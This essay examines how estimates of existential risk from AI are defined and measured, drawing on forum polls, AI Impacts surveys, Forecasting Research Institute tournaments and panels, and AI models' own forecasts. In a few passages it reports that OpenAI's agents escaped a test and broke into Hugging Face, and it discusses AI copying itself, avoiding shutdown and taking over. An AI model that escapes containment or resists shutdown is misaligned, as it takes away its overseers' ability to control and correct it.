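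Another LessWrong post objects that people can defend a low p(doom) by leaving out most kinds of disempowerment. Suppose AI systems take nearly all of the four billion or so galaxies that humanity might otherwise reach and leave people the Solar System. Many would not call this doom, but it fits Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. If doom excludes such outcomes, a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% or even 98% chance of existential catastrophe. The post compares this to a "motte and bailey", the tactic of defending a modest claim (AI probably won't kill everyone) and then acting as if one had defended an ambitious one (humanity will probably keep its future).

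The same ambiguity can make a speaker seem more pessimistic. Someone who counts even mild disempowerment as doom can report a very high p(doom) while putting the chance of extinction at only 50%.

The post is right that the numbers are compatible, but it offers little evidence that people exploit this. Its one named example is Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put existential risk at 0–10%. If he meant Bostrom's definition, he was unusually optimistic about humanity's control of its future. He may equally have meant extinction, as many people do when they say "existential", in which case he was not hiding a second claim.

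Several readers defended the popular sense. A country that calls a war "existential" means that it might be destroyed, not that it might grow more slowly. They argued that most people judge a future against what they have now, so losing galaxies that nobody has visited should not be in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. Supporters of the broad definition answered that Bostrom's term is meant to cover lost potential because few people would otherwise consider it when deciding how fast to build AI.

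One critic added that the middle case hardly matters in practice, because an AI system that seized the universe and still respected humans would be "threading an incredibly fine needle". That may be a good reason to give the case a low probability, but a definition should still include it, because people who disagree about how likely it is need a common word for it.

Another reader proposed counting a future as extremely bad if its total value were less than a thousand times that of the happiest billion human lives in 2024. Humanity could lose 99% of a vast potential and still be far above this threshold, so people wouldn't have to call a wonderful future a catastrophe. But they would have to compare the value of very different lives, and there is no obvious reason to choose a thousand rather than a hundred or a million.

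*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate kinds of existential catastrophe. Its probability calculation has a separate branch for gradual disempowerment without a disaster. A forecaster who wants something simpler can give one probability for extinction and another for existential catastrophe. If these are 15% and 20%, only 5 percentage points remain for futures in which people survive but lose most of their potential. If they are 15% and 90%, such futures account for 75 points, and reporting the forecaster's p(doom) as "15%" would leave out most of the existential risk they expect.

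### A poll of 21 forum users

A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, arranged possible futures from worst to best and asked users for the mildest one they would still call doom. Vast suffering and human extinction were near the worst end. In milder futures, AI kept a thousand people alive in a space station forever, or took control without bloodshed while human welfare rose rapidly. In the mildest, humans kept control and everyone became much better off, but inequality grew.

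Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. This is a little surprising because Bostrom's broader concept is well known on the forum and many of its users give great weight to the far future.

The result is weak evidence of what AI researchers or the public think. The respondents chose to take part, and a few probably came from LessWrong after the organizer advertised the poll there. Even if they had been a random sample, 17 answers out of 21 would be compatible with a true share from about 60% to 92%. The single scale also forced everyone to accept roughly the same ranking of futures. One user rejected the intermediate cases, arguing that people who are powerless and in the way "end up dead".

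The poll also asked how likely these outcomes were if AGI arrived. The median estimate for a catastrophe with mass loss of life was 15%, from twelve answers. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, from no more than seven answers. One respondent gave 15% for catastrophe and 60% for disempowerment, and considered even a gentle AI takeover to be doom because humanity would lose so much of its future. This respondent's p(doom) was therefore 75%, but it would be 15% under the majority's definition.

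This respondent would nevertheless have accepted a p(doom) of up to 80% before calling AGI development unacceptable, partly because people who had lost control might still get help with poverty, disease and ageing. The median limit was 1%, again from a handful of answers. Another user, for whom doom meant extinction, said that setting any such limit means choosing how many people one is willing to kill on average. With eight billion people alive, a 1% limit would mean an average of 80 million deaths.

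## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Christiano gave separate probabilities for takeover, death and a ruined future. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has instead asked thousands of AI researchers for a single probability that covers two outcomes. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10% may mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse.

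In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace explains that she did not limit the question to extinction because some outcomes would effectively end humanity without killing everyone. She acknowledges that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability concerns literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote comments about other outcomes.

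The question also has no deadline, does not specify a cause, and is not conditional on AGI arriving. Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period to 2070 and excludes misuse, so someone who agreed with him about everything should give AI Impacts a higher number than his.

### Who answered

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, each time writing to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It lists the number of respondents to each survey alongside its latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

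| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wordings of the main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | None |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | Two |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Three |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Three |

In 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people, offered payments of about $50 and sent several reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

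### Three wordings of one question

Each respondent in 2023 saw only one of the three wordings. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these results for 2022 and 2023:

| Wording | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | 2023 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General**: future AI advances cause the outcome | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
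| **Control**: human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| **100-year**: future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the probability a reader would reach by weighting every researcher's estimate equally.

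The control question produced the highest answers, which is odd because it covers less than the general question. The general question covers any catastrophe that results from AI advances, including misuse as well as humans being unable to control AI. Someone who answered both questions consistently could not give the control question a higher probability.

AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random and nobody saw more than one, so no respondent gave inconsistent answers across wordings. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any difference between their answers comes from either chance or the wording. If everyone had seen all three wordings, many would probably have adjusted their later answers to fit their earlier ones, hiding the effect.

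Chance is an unlikely explanation. The answers to the general and control questions had standard deviations of 23 and 26 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The actual difference was 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The control question also had the higher median and mean in 2022.

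One possible explanation is that naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it. Another possible explanation is that some respondents took the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI and, in that case, a 20% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The researcher should answer 10% to the control question, but would answer 20% if they misread it as conditional.

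The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Respondents favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. About 51% of those who saw the control question answered 10% or more, compared with 41% to 50% for each of the other wordings. A difference of ten percentage points or less in that share was enough to double the median.

Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. Taken literally, the means imply that researchers expected about 89% of the risk to fall within a century (14.4 ÷ 16.2). Or they may have pictured a catastrophe in the coming decades whichever wording they saw, and paid little attention to the deadline.

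Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although the two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. The answer format also affected the forecasts for all tasks. Researchers who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away.

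### The question about "extremely bad" outcomes

AI Impacts also asks about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", its term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than AGI. Respondents assume that such machines will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The example given for "extremely bad" is human extinction.

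*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2016, when this was the only question about extinction. In 2023 the median was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. That year 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The 9% mean for the "extremely bad" question is hard to reconcile with the 16.2% for the general question. The "extremely bad" question assumes that the machines arrive, so doubts about their arrival should not lower the answer. It could also cover disasters less severe than extinction or permanent disempowerment. Its probability should therefore be higher, unless respondents saw a large risk from weaker AI systems. Differences between groups of respondents can't explain the gap either, because almost everyone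 answered this question and then one of the three wordings of the main question.

The format is a more likely reason. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must also consider good and neutral futures, so they may give the worst outcome a lower probability than they would give extinction or disempowerment if asked about that alone.

Answers to the two questions also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have reported that researchers had become much less worried or that their views had barely changed, depending on which question they used.

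### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%.

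The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is a better guide than the median to how much opinion changed. At least 41% of the people who saw the general question in 2023 had already given 10% or more, so a modest shift could double the median. Some of the shift may also reflect a change in who took part, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. But the researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task also moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042, which is some evidence that their views had changed.

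The survey also found that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. This figure combines the answers to all three wordings (1,489 people), including the control question, which drew higher answers in earlier surveys. Across the three wordings, the mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance.

The commentator Richard Hanania reports that the median estimate was 10%, with a quarter of the researchers putting the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything" and asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. But people who disagree about the number can still agree that the risk deserves attention, as with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. In the same survey, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, while 34% preferred faster AI progress and 34% preferred slower.

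AI Impacts published the results more than 18 months after the researchers answered. They had answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings. The survey probably also underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

Most respondents worried more about other harms. About 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because a person can think catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about a lesser harm that seems almost certain.

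### Criticism of the questions and the sample

The 2023 results made headlines in January 2024, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in the survey. He objected that its scenarios were vague and that it did not specify how AI would cause human extinction. Grace told the magazine that people are interested in what AI researchers think about these matters.

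Van Erven is right that the answers give little information about what respondents imagined. The 2023 survey also asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait, so some researchers may have had a different kind of catastrophe in mind. But vagueness alone does not explain the high numbers, because respondents gave higher answers to the one wording that specifies a cause than to the general question.

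Some headlines were less precise than the survey. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* leaves out disempowerment and presents the median answer of a divided group as a shared view. The article also describes the 5% as the chance that AI becomes "uncontrollable" and wipes out humanity, but the median answer to the question that mentioned control was 10%. Grace put little weight on the precise figure and said that researchers' "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was more telling. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* repeated her remarks.

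Other critics suspected that only a few people had answered the questions about extinction, or that worried researchers had been more willing to take part. In its reply, AI Impacts points out that only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year question because it had randomly given the rest one of two other wordings. About 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end of the survey, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Even if all those who left or skipped the question had been the least worried, the overall median would still have been 5%.

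The 85% who didn't respond are a bigger problem, since nobody knows what they would have answered. In the 2025 journal version of the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. However, women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were also less likely to take part but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall result.

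AI Impacts' best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result is the median answer from researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as the whole group's, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction. This is good evidence, but the matching medians also raise doubts about how much expertise the number reflects. For many of these researchers, 5% may simply have meant "unlikely but possible".

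People who say 5% might also choose a far smaller number if they were used to thinking about rare events. In one experiment, researchers gave college graduates examples of small risks, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way. Superforecasters, who have practice with probabilities, also give much lower figures than AI experts.

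Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that AI researchers have more mathematical training than most people, and that those who have thought a lot about advanced AI tend to give slightly higher numbers. These points are reasonable, but nobody has repeated the experiment with AI researchers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Grace and her colleagues themselves warn that expertise in AI does not make someone good at forecasting.

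### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a version of AI Impacts' general question before and after an event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

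Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer, while 29 chose a higher range and 6 a lower one. Views changed most among people who knew little about the subject.

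| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the apparent fall in that group could easily be due to chance. The pattern in the other groups is clearer, but it does not show that the newcomers' estimates became more accurate. They had just heard a well-known advocate make his case, and some may have felt pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous.

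Even before the talk, the audience's median was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023. Much of that gap is probably due to self-selection, since people chose to attend an evening event about a book whose title refers to everyone dying. Kestin and Soares also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers were conditional probabilities, unlike those that researchers gave to AI Impacts.

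The answer format may also have raised the Harvard audience's estimates. AI Impacts let researchers type any number, but the audience had to choose one of seven ranges. The middle option was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and only two options were below 20%. An unsure person who picked the middle option would have given a far higher estimate than the median AI researcher.

### The answers of 241 language models

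In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question in its exact wording, five times at each reasoning level a model offered (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model also had to choose the most likely cause from four options and explain its answer briefly.

The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Loss of control over AI was the chosen cause in 88% of answers, and competition between developers or states in 10%.

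Agreement among 241 models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who considered the question independently. The models learned from overlapping text, including published p(doom) figures and probably AI Impacts' own results, and their developers then trained them in similar ways. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the 10% probably reflects an average of what people have written, and warns that users could mistake it for a human consensus that does not exist.

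The models were not simply repeating the published answer to the question. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and AI Impacts did not publish the later median of 10% until September 2026, when about half of the models had been available for at least six months. But a model could have learned the figure from many other sources, because 10% is common in the wider debate. For example, it was the median for the control question and is Ord's estimate for unaligned AI.

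More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is a rough indicator of capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates. However, newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although their estimates were closer together. Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it raised the upper limit of the range that models gave around them.

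A single answer from one model is unreliable. Differences between models and their settings explained only about half of the variation in individual answers, and the rest appeared when Kauk asked the same model the same question again. Averaging five answers made the results much more reliable, but all of them came from one English prompt, and a different wording might have changed them, as it did the researchers' answers. Kauk also cautions that a model's output is not a belief. Researchers could test whether models are repeating human forecasts by withholding published estimates from their training. If the models still answered about 10%, repetition would no longer explain the figure.

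## The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about deaths

AI Impacts left its respondents to decide what would count as "severe disempowerment". The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make and judge forecasts, instead defines its events by how many people die or survive, so a census would show whether one had happened. It calls an event a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. It treats humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remain.

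### The 2022 tournament

The institute used both thresholds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts in AI or other fields relevant to existential risk, and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mainly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, explains that participants worked through four stages, discussing the questions in teams and revising their forecasts and written explanations. The institute wanted participants to persuade one another, so it gave prizes for good explanations.

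| AI causes this by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the lower row by the upper one gives the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These ratios are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But they suggest that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a disaster would kill nearly everyone.

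The choice of threshold also changed which danger looked worse. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they rated AI about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive. Although their estimates differed, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

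The superforecasters' low estimates partly reflect doubts that AGI would arrive in time. In a separate set of answers, they put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or about 1% if AGI or similarly transformative AI existed by 2070. The overall probability of extinction must be at least as large as the part that comes from futures with AGI:

P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070)

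Someone who gave both answers could therefore put the probability of AGI by 2070 no higher than 22.5% (0.225 ÷ 1). The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people now expect AGI sooner than they did then.

The experts were an unusual group too. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long considered AI a leading threat. One reader of Hadshar's summary noticed that four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the background material were 5%, and suggested that the experts had stayed close to that number. A participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others did not want to look extreme by going above Ord's 10%.

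The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their forecasting records do not show which group to believe.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people according to how close their probabilities came to what happened. This does not work for a question about 2100, because most participants will be dead before anyone knows the answer. Even if they could wait, nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity went extinct. Prizes can be awarded only if humanity survives, so a forecast of 0% earns the most, whatever the forecaster believes.

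For its long-range questions, the institute used "reciprocal scoring" instead. Participants predicted how other participants would answer, and scored better the closer they came. For example, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe was 2.13%, so someone who predicted a median of 3% would have scored well and someone who predicted 20% would have scored badly. If everyone expects the others to think carefully about a question, the best way to predict their answer is to think carefully about it too.

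The weakness of this method is that it rewards agreement, which can differ from accuracy. A participant who noticed a danger that everyone else missed would score better by predicting the others' mistaken forecasts. The participants most worried about AI also tended to overestimate how worried the others were, which would have lowered their scores.

The people who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the superforecasters, the top fifth put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to forecasts for the end of the century. The method is also somewhat circular, since people who already think like a sceptical majority will find its answers easier to predict.

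### What a death count leaves out

An AI takeover that killed no one would meet neither threshold, although Bostrom or Ord might well call it an existential catastrophe. An engineered plague that killed 15% of humanity would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within thirty years.

The forecasters' estimates of existential risk therefore can't be worked out from their answers. They could be higher than their figures for both extinction and catastrophe, although one reader of the tournament results guessed that they would lie between the two. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people and an 11% chance to a permanent AI takeover that kills fewer. If the survivors of the catastrophe never recover their future, the total existential risk is 13%, more than six times the figure for catastrophe.

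The five-year window excludes slow disasters. If changes caused by AI killed an extra 1% of people every year, the extra deaths would total about 5% of the population in five years and 18% in twenty. The disaster would never count as a catastrophe, although it would eventually kill far more people than one that just passed the threshold.

A census also cannot show whether AI was to blame. If a chatbot helped a terrorist group with one step in making a virus that killed 900 million people, everyone could agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about whether this was an AI catastrophe.

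### The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts

The tournament had shown a large disagreement without explaining it, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute, describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

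The Forecasting Research Institute's questions defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", measured by the size of the world's economy or population. This definition includes futures in which people survive but never rebuild civilization, but not an AI takeover under which people remain numerous and prosperous.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts said the arguments were not the reason. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's case well. The sceptics also put in more time, typically about 80 hours compared with 31 for the concerned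 group.

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, so doubts about powerful AI did not explain the gap either. If such AI were the only kind that could cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe if it arrived would be about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 0.88).

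The two groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond humans in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents.

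Participants were asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, so the sceptics also expected this to happen eventually.

A question about a longer period and a broader set of harms almost closed the gap.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned group | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
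|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The time frame and the event both changed, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. A rough calculation suggests that both mattered for the sceptics, who spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years. If they had spread it perfectly evenly, about 2.3% would fall before 2100 (30% × 77 ÷ 1,000). This is far below 30% but about 19 times the 0.12% they gave to an existential catastrophe in the same period.

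The two groups may also have had very different expectations despite their similar totals. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100. A member of that group who answered 40% might have been picturing human extinction in 2050, while a sceptic who answered 30% might have been picturing widespread misery in 2800. Those two people would want governments to do quite different things now.

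Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to such demonstrations. The concerned group would be less worried if no such capabilities appeared after years of progress.

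Even so, they expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap on average. OpenAI's agents have since escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. This is at least a partial demonstration, so the sceptics might give higher estimates if the institute repeated the exercise.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post discussed why the concerned group relied more on theory. One suggested that the sceptics could point to the past, in which no technology had killed everyone, while anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to argue from theory. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that it did not make the theory more reliable, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. This reader thought that such an argument is probably not strong if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records.

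### The 2026 survey of AI experts

The institute also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to track opinion over time. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of attempts to quantify existential risk from AI, advises the panel and thinks it extremely valuable, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth survey wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

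The survey asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, using the same 10% threshold and five-year window as the tournament. Some questions asked respondents to assume a particular pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without either assumption.

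| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Without an assumed pace | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% is twice the experts' unconditional estimate for 2100, so quoting it without its condition overstates their forecast. In their estimates, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that one reason is that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

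The panel's 5% is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for the same threshold and deadline. This is only weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contained different people. The event was defined almost identically both times, so the definition cannot explain much of the difference.

The survey also covered catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each person, and the median share was 67%. Under slow progress, it was roughly 30%. If AI's 2% in the slow scenario is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves nearly 5% for everything else. Rapid progress also leaves 5%, so the experts seem to have treated AI mainly as adding to the other dangers.

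They disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who attributed a smaller share saw the main non-AI threats as substantial dangers in their own right. Their estimates may therefore differ partly because they would classify the same event differently, even though the death count is fixed.

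### How the probability falls as the threshold rises

The experts thought AI was much more likely to cause a smaller disaster. They gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the general public at 35%. Some AI laws use similar death thresholds. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

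The experts thought that if the event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it will come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of about 31% and 16%.

| Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 62% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% |
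| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 3% |

The probability falls slowly over most of this range. Going from 50 deaths to more than 800 million raises the threshold by a factor of 16 million but lowers the probability by a factor of only 31. If the decline were even, each tenfold increase in deaths would cut the probability by a factor of about 1.6. The decline would be slower still for deaths alone, since the 62% also includes events that do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone.

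The final increase in the death toll, from a tenth of humanity to nearly all of it, is also about tenfold. The tournament experts' probability fell by a factor of four and the superforecasters' by a factor of almost six. The steeper fall at this step makes sense because the last survivors in remote places would be the hardest to kill.

Forecasters on the LEAP panel differed over whether smaller disasters would prevent larger ones. Some expected an early disaster to shock governments into imposing protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, a high probability of a smaller disaster helps to explain a low probability of a larger one. Others might take such a disaster as evidence that AI is hard to control, and raise their estimates for the worst outcomes.

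### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a project that publishes forecasts made by AI models. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute runs the forecasts every week and publishes the median. At launch it used four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

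| Models' median on September 10, 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' 6% for 2050 is three times the human experts' 2%, and their 12.3% for 2100 is more than twice the experts' 5%. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so Opus 5 was slightly more optimistic than the median expert.

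To show how widely forecasts vary, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post contrasts the experts' figures with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei. But Amodei gave a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly", a vague outcome that the post relabels as extinction. The experts' figures are for a precisely defined event that more than seven billion people could survive, so the post is comparing forecasts of different outcomes.

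The Outlook also forecasts smaller losses, including those from AI incidents, cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. In a *Financial Times* column, Tim Harford says the losses range from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. A loss can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

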